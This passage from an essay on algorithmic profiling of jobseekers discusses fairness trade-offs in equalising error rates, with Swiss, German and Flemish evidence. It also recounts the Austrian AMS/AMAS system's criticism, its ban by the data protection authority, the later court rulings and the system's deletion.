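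Räz found a similar trade-off in the Swiss records, which are much larger. He measured unfairness as a difference in false alarms. When he equalised false alarms between age groups, the share of at-risk people the model identified fell from 80 to 66 per cent. Among 1,000 jobseekers, the model would have found 132 of the roughly 200 at risk instead of 160. Fewer people would have had to attend an unnecessary course because of their age group, but 28 more at-risk people would have gone without help.

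An office could reasonably accept this drawback where a false alarm leads to a compulsory measure, and reject it where the measure is a voluntary place on a good course, but it cannot make that choice by examining the model.

Equalising errors also affects individual explanations. If an office uses a different threshold for each age group, two people with the same predicted risk of 40 per cent may be treated differently. In a truthful letter to the one who must attend the course, the office would have to explain that the threshold is lower for people of her age. She might well consider that unjust, although the office introduced the separate thresholds to be fairer.

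Räz does not think that equal error rates make a system just. A model can have equal false alarm rates for every group and still reproduce inequalities in the historical data. For example, women in Switzerland have a higher rate of long-term unemployment than men, and a model may predict this correctly without making more mistakes about women.

The problem also occurs outside Austria and Switzerland. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of their German study, found that models that performed well on average could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups. In Flanders, according to the 2021 version, the statistical model was more accurate than a simple rule, but its false alarms were distributed more unequally. Raising the model's threshold reduced this inequality because fewer people from minorities then scored above it. Agencies therefore have to look for such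 differences, and they will often have to give up some accuracy to reduce them.

### Who found the faults

Defenders of transparency can reply that people cannot object to a fault they cannot see. The AMAS case partly supports this. The service at first published neither its data nor a detailed description of the model, and released the document with the weights on request. Criticism from journalists, researchers and privacy groups followed. The ombud sent Buchinger 20 questions in March 2019. A campaigner from the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the source code that June, and AMS (2019) answered with a list of the open-source programs its contractor used. The Austrian Academy of Sciences studied the system with computer scientists in Vienna and recommended that the people affected have rights of access and objection.

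All these people were outsiders who examined the formula or the plans for it, and none of them needed an explanation of an individual jobseeker's prediction. This is a strong argument for interpretable models, since a random forest would not have had a single weight for women that a newspaper could print. It is a weaker argument for procedural justice towards the individual, because AMS could have published the weights without explaining any prediction to anyone. The unequal errors remained hidden for longer. Achterhold and colleagues reported them in 2025, after the project had ended, and had to rely on data from a survey with a different purpose.

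AMS kept the terms after people criticised them. Kayser-Bril quotes Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, who thought the system probably broke the European Union's main directive on equal treatment of women and men, and that caseworkers' power to overrule it "would be no defense". Johannes Kopf, another member of the service's board, answered that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women. AMS had not assessed the system's wider effects in advance because it did not regard AMAS as a major change to its existing practice.

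In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMS from using the system from January 2021, when caseworkers would have had to start working with it. The authority objected that no law authorised this kind of profiling specifically enough, and that the predictions amounted to automated decisions. Both objections would also have applied to a model that did not use sex or age.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside three years later. The lower court then reconsidered the case and, according to Eurofound (2025), ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, because advisers kept full authority over the decision. PPC Land quotes the court's finding that a personal interview always came before the adviser's assessment. The courts did not decide in any of these rulings whether the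 terms for women and older people were discriminatory.

By then the service no longer had the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. Exposure may have helped bring about the ban, but it did not produce a fairer formula or a judgment on the old one. Kopf welcomed the ruling and complained that the public had condemned the system prematurely. He said that AMS would not revive it, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. If the service builds an AI successor, outsiders may have no published weights to argue about.
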